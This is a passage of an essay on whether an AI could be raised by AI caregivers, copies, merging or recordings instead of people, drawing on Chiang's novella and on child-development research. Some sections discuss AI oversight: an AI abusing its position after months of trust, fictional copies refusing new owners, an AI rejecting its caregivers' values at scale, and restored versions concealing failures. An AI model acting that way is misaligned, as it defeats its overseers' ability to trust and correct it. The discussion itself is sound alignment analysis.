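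Ana, a former zookeeper who has raised a digient called Jax, concludes that it takes twenty years to acquire the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible". In computer science, data are incompressible if no program shorter than the data can reproduce them. This limits how short a description of the data can be, but a computer can still copy an incompressible file as fast as any other file of the same size. Language models are also evidence against a strict reading of her claim, since they have learned a great deal about the world from more text than a person could read in hundreds of lifetimes. Her claim is stronger for experience that consists of other people's reactions, because a faster computer doesn't make people react any faster.

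The story can't test any of this, because Chiang decided how each experiment turned out. *The Everyday Life of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a scholarly reading of the novella, finds in it the broader idea that intelligence and friendship grow from knowledge and experience built up slowly in everyday life. Copying is compatible with that idea. Ana accepts that someone could copy all of Jax's experience any number of times, and she objects to selling the copies on moral grounds.

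### Passing on norms

Human caregivers matter least for teaching norms, because people have written so many of them down. Kutasov and colleagues improved Claude's conduct with lessons that Claude had largely written. An AI caregiver could explain a norm, give examples and answer questions, though its own norms would ultimately have to come from people. A copy keeps every norm the original learned. Merging should work well for norms that most people share and badly for those they dispute. Recordings show norms in use, including how people react when somebody breaks one, but an AI watching them can't break a norm itself and get a reaction.

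The difficulty is that norms change. Gopnik points out in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that each generation grows up in a somewhat different world and needs partly new values. Caregivers pass on what earlier generations worked out but also give children a protected place to experiment, and children may change or reject what they learn. She thinks this is how people have always dealt with their own alignment problem. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* summarizes her view as supporting the other person's growing autonomy rather than an outcome the caregiver chose in advance.

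Recordings and copies do poorly by that standard because they go out of date. Films made this year would still teach this year's norms in ten years, whereas human caregivers would pass on changes in the wider society. An AI caregiver could keep up only if somebody updated it or let it learn from people.

Rewards are also a weak basis for this kind of care. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She began forcing water on the boy to earn more. Christian argues that parents use such incentives as a short-term tactic within a relationship that has broader aims. He adds that good care helps people stop needing it and sometimes means refusing what they want.

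None of this strictly requires a human. An AI caregiver could say no, ask for the learner's reasons and concede an argument. In Chiang's novella, a digient named Marco asks whether being ready to make his own decisions just means always agreeing with his owner, and the owner admits that it doesn't. An AI caregiver could make the same admission if its developer allowed it to.

Developers may have good reason to give an AI less freedom to reject its caregivers' values than parents give a child, whoever the caregivers are. A teenager who rejects her parents' values has little power to impose her own, but an AI that did so might already be running as a million copies. Gopnik herself says only that human caregiving has served the community well "so far".

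### Giving social instincts real people to respond to

A substitute can satisfy an instinct without producing what the instinct normally leads to. In an experiment described in *The Nature of Love* (1958), the psychologist Harry Harlow separated eight rhesus monkeys from their mothers soon after birth and gave each of them two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The wire mother supplied milk to four of the monkeys and the cloth mother to the other four, but all eight spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother. Yet many monkeys that grew up with only a cloth mother for company couldn't mate as adults, and many of the females that had young neglected or attacked them.

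The company of other young monkeys prevented or reversed much of this damage. In *Social Deprivation in Monkeys* (1962), Harry and Margaret Harlow reported that infants with cloth mothers developed nearly normal social behavior if they spent 20 minutes a day in a playroom with other infants. In *Social Rehabilitation of Isolate-Reared Monkeys* (1972), Suomi and Harlow took four monkeys that had lived alone for their first six months, housed them near normal monkeys three months younger, and let them play together regularly. The younger monkeys clung to them and later played with them, and after about six months most of the abnormal behavior had gone. But peers didn't fully replace mothers. Later studies found that monkeys reared only with peers were more fearful and coped worse with stress.

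The groups were tiny, and results from rhesus monkeys may not apply to people. Still, they suggest that a small amount of the right company may have a large effect. Twenty minutes a day for ten years comes to about 1,200 hours, or 4% of the central estimate for a child. If an AI needed no more than that from people, AI caregivers could supply the rest.

However, the playmates in these experiments were other monkeys, the animals the infants would have to live among, whereas an AI would have to live among people. Hand-rearing leads wolves to accept people as social partners, and by the same logic an AI raised by other AIs might treat AIs as its own kind and people as strangers. It is unclear whether a few hours with humans would correct that.

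Copying would preserve whatever attachments the original formed, including inconvenient ones. In Chiang's story, a digital assistant named Andro becomes so loyal to the man who trained him that copies refuse to work for anyone else. The company that wants to buy him tries a filter that makes each new owner look and sound like the trainer, but the copies see through it within a couple of hours. The trainer then needs several years to raise a version that will accept other people.

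Recordings may fail to engage the instincts at all. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (2003), Kuhl, Tsao and Liu gave nine-month-old American babies twelve sessions of about 25 minutes with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with toys. Afterward the babies could tell apart two Mandarin sounds that English speakers find hard to distinguish. Babies who got the same material on video or as sound alone did not learn to do this. The live sessions may have worked because a person who looks at a baby and responds to it holds its attention. Programmers could perhaps make an AI attend closely to recordings, so it might lose less than a baby does by learning from them.

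Merging does better, because every copy meets a live person, though that person is a stranger at first. Some social instincts work with strangers. Christian describes experiments by the psychologist Felix Warneken in which 18-month-olds, unasked, helped an adult who was reaching for an object or trying to open a door with full hands. An AI with a similar instinct could practice it with a hundred people at once, but it would take longer to learn what it is like to lose the good opinion of someone it had come to admire.

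### A relationship with something at stake

In most families a parent and child can hurt each other and neither can undo it, so both have a reason to apologize and to be careful next time. A developer can undo almost anything by restoring an AI from a saved copy. When one digient in Chiang's story picks up a swear word, the company restores all the digients to their state three days earlier, and they lose the memory of rolling down a hill for the first time.

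Later in the story, a firm that sells artificial lovers proposes to restore and adjust each digient until it suits its customer. Ana objects that there is no "give and take" if only one side has to adapt. Her objection also applies to an upbringing with human caregivers, because if the developer erased every quarrel, the AI would never have to make up after one. Human caregivers are therefore not enough for this function, and the developer would also have to give up some of its power to restore the AI to an earlier state.

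In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), Mossakowski, a computer scientist, and Grass, a philosopher, use game theory to describe what a better relationship would require. They discuss the Berge equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for the other. Suppose that a player who helps loses 1 point and the other gains 3. Players who care only about their own scores won't help, and both get 0. In the Berge equilibrium both help, and each gets 2. For this to work, each player must know what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to help in return, and be able to detect and penalize betrayal. Mossakowski and Grass think current AI development meets none of these conditions.

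Gopnik would require less. She argues that care differs from a contract because it needs no repayment. A father looking after a helpless infant expands his own interests to include the baby's, rather than trading one against the other. On her account, the relationship can be very unequal as long as the caregiver really cares.

It is hard to say whether an AI caregiver could meet even that lower standard. If its developer rewarded it for the learner's welfare, it might behave exactly as a devoted parent would. But a human caregiver gives up years that they can't get back, while a developer could pause the AI, copy it or erase its memory of the learner without setting back the AI's own goals, unless someone had designed those goals to include the relationship.

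Paying people doesn't guarantee affection either. In Chiang's story, a company requires its trainers to wear a patch that doses them with bonding drugs whenever they are with their digients. Ana calls this "industrialized caregiving", though she considers taking the job. She also believes that affection makes trainers more patient, so the company is at least right that it needs affection and can't get it from wages alone.

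Copying raises a different problem, because a relationship creates obligations. Ana argues that each copy of Jax would have lived through the same hopes and disappointments, and so would deserve some respect. The company she is talking to refuses because it wants intelligent products rather than employees. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be conscious even if its designers try to avoid it. If he is right, the price of $2.64 per copy leaves out whatever obligations the developer would have to a million such beings.

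Merging would leave an AI with memories of many brief friendships that happened at the same time. Recordings provide no relationship, because the people in them have nothing to gain or lose from the viewer.

### Extending trust in steps

Caregivers also find out what a learner is like by raising it. Parents let a child walk to the corner shop alone, see what happens, and then allow a longer trip. Mossakowski and Grass want developers to treat AI similarly, an approach they call autonomy-supporting parenting. Developers would start with strong guidance and gradually hand over decisions, beginning in limited areas. People would maintain the relationship through dialogue and negotiation, and the aim is for the AI to hold its values as its own instead of merely complying.

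They admit that this is risky, but argue that permanent control would have to succeed forever, while a gradual handover lets mistakes happen early, when the AI can do less damage. They predict that an AI raised this way would cheat and deceive less, and would decide better in situations its rules didn't cover. Nobody has yet tested this prediction.

The paper's one practical example is Cade, an agent built on Claude that emailed its authors after they published an earlier version. At first a person had to approve everything Cade did in the outside world. Over about three months, Cade's operator let it write, send emails and approach people on its own, with the two negotiating each step. Cade also recorded cases in which Claude's training inclined it to move away from a position it had written down, and it held to its position in one case out of seven.

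Mossakowski and Grass conclude that Cade's treatment met their first three criteria, but they can't tell whether Cade's values are its own. Much of the evidence comes from Cade's account, although the operator confirmed the design. The case suggests that an operator can hand over authority in steps, but it provides little evidence about whether doing so makes an AI more trustworthy.

A simple model shows how long such a handover might take. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the first task, an AI that has completed *n* tasks without a failure has an estimated 1 / (*n* + 2) chance of failing the next one. A developer that accepts an expected loss of $100 per task can then trust the AI with a task where failure would cost $1,000 after 8 successes, because the estimated chance of failure is 1 in 10. If failure would cost $100,000, the AI needs 998 successes. Each tenfold increase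 in the stakes requires about ten times as many.

Copies can build such a record quickly. A thousand copies could each do one task in an afternoon, and any fault they shared would have a thousand chances to appear. But if an AI abuses its position only after six months of growing responsibility, finding out takes six months. The model also depends on earlier tasks being like later ones, and an AI that behaves well with small sums may behave differently when it could gain a great deal.

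Merging copies of the AI makes the record harder to interpret, since people would have tested the separate copies and not the combined AI. Restoring saved versions can make the record worthless, because if a developer goes back to an earlier version after every failure and counts only the successes, even a bad AI will eventually have a clean record.

AI caregivers could supervise far more tasks than people could, but people would then have to rely on the caregivers' reports. The people who will live with the AI need some evidence of their own. Recordings can't provide it, because an AI learning from them doesn't act.

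### Evidence from institutions and kibbutzim

Studies of children give a better idea of how much harm a poor substitute can do. The strongest is the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began in 2000 with children living in Romanian institutions. Ordinary comparisons of institutions and families are unreliable because families may choose the healthier children, so the researchers assigned 136 children aged 6 to 31 months at random. Half went to foster families that the project recruited, paid and supported, and half continued with the usual care. The researchers also followed 72 children from the same city who had never lived in an institution.

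Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues reported the test scores in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (2007). Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues measured attachment in *Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children* (2010). A securely attached child goes to a particular caregiver for comfort and explores more confidently when that person is near.

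| | Usual care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental score at 42 months | 77.1 | 85.7 | 103.4 |
| IQ at 54 months | 73.3 | 81.0 | 109.3 |
| Securely attached at 42 months | 17.5% | 49.2% | 64.9% |

Foster care closed about a third of the gap in developmental scores at 42 months and two-thirds of the gap in secure attachment. Children who moved before 18 months averaged 94.4 on the developmental test, compared with 79.7 for those who moved after 30 months. The real benefit was probably larger than the table shows, because some children in the usual-care group later moved to families, and the researchers still counted them in their original group.

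The foster parents were themselves substitutes, paid strangers who took over when the children were nearly two on average. The children still did much better with them than in an institution, which is encouraging for a developer that plans to hire caregivers. But moving to a family changed many things at once, including the number of children per adult, the toys, the daily routine and how long the same adult stayed. The trial can't show which of these mattered most, and it tested only human care.

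Israeli kibbutzim, which are collective communities, provide a narrower comparison. Infants there spent the day with trained caregivers and the late afternoon and evening with their parents. In some kibbutzim they slept at home, and in others they slept together in a children's house, where women from the community took turns keeping watch. *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) compared 25 infants who slept at home with 23 who slept communally. Of those who slept at home, 80% were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48% of those who slept communally.

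The two groups had similar daytime care, and the researchers found no difference in how mothers played with their infants. The most likely explanation for the gap in secure attachment is that a baby who woke up frightened in the children's house was tended by an unfamiliar woman, and sometimes had to wait for her. But families weren't assigned at random, and the study included so few infants that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 58 percentage points. About half of the infants who slept communally were still securely attached, so shared care did not rule out secure attachment.

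This suggests that a familiar caregiver may matter most when something has gone wrong. A developer could let strangers or AI caregivers handle routine hours and keep the same few people on call for moments of distress. The developer could also pause the AI at night so that it never wakes up to a stranger.

### Whether more hours help

Above some level, extra hours may add little. *Does the Amount of Time Mothers Spend With Children or Adolescents Matter?* (Milkie, Nomaguchi and Denny, 2015) used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the American survey behind the central estimate of caregiver hours. For 1,605 children aged 3 to 11, diaries of one weekday and one weekend day recorded how long the mother was doing something with the child and how long she was merely available. After allowing for family income, the mother's education and other differences, the study found no link between these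 hours and the children's behavior, emotional problems, or reading and mathematics scores. Among adolescents, more time in shared activities with the mother was associated with less delinquent behavior.

The study drew criticism, including from the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. Its most obvious weakness, which the economist Justin Wolfers pointed out in the New York Times, is that two days are a poor sample of a childhood. A mother who is usually at home may have been traveling on a diary day, and such errors make a real effect look smaller. If only a third of the variation in the diaries reflects lasting differences between families, a simple comparison will show only about a third of the true effect, which is easy to miss even with 1,605 children.

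A mother may also spend more time with a son because he is struggling at school, which would hide any benefit of the extra time. A child who sees less of its mother usually has a father, grandparent or teacher there instead, so the study compared different mixes of care more than different amounts.

The study also covered children over 3 living in ordinary families, nearly all of whom had already had thousands of hours of care, so it doesn't conflict with the Bucharest trial. Both results are consistent with extra care helping a lot when a child has almost no individual care, and helping little beyond some point within the normal range. Neither study shows where that point is, so a developer can't tell from them whether 2,000 live hours would do as well as 29,300, but does have a reason not to assume that every hour counts equally.

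### Why the evidence may not apply to a machine

Isolation harms children and monkeys because they have instincts that require company. In a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that a brain can work well without the usual motives for compassion and friendship. He expects brain-like AI to be easier to build without those motives, because programmers would have to add compassion and don't yet know how. An AI that lacked them might suffer no harm in a Romanian institution and gain nothing from a foster family.

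*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* distinguishes two ways to argue from humans to machines. The first applies if an AI is like a human in every respect. Whatever is true of humans would then be true of the AI, and developers could apply the Bucharest results directly. Byrnes doubts that any AI will be that similar. It probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones. Its makers might also reproduce only the fifth of the brain's social circuitry that accounts for most human social behavior. For an AI that differs in these ways, developers would need the second, harder argument, which works out how each instinct combines with experience to produce moral intuitions, and Byrnes says nobody has yet written the textbook on that.

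Byrnes doubts that an AI would need a loving family, but the same gap makes it hard to know whether it would. The kind of experience that would suit an AI depends on the instincts, and he thinks it is premature to choose the experience before anyone understands them.

Developers could also change the AI's instincts to suit the substitute, for example by making it content with the company of other AIs. Chiang's puzzle-solving digients illustrate the risk. In the story, their designers made them need people less so that software could teach them, but few people wanted to be around them. An AI that needed nothing from people might be cheap to raise, but needing people may be part of what makes a child care what others think.

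A developer could settle some of this by raising twenty AIs with people and twenty with AI caregivers, all starting from identical code, and comparing how they treated strangers afterward. Raising all forty for 29,300 hours each would cost about $57 million, at $90 an hour for the people and $6.90 for the AI caregivers. Nobody could ethically do this with children. The more closely the AIs' instincts resembled a child's, the more the result would reveal about human upbringing, but the experiment would also be harder to justify.
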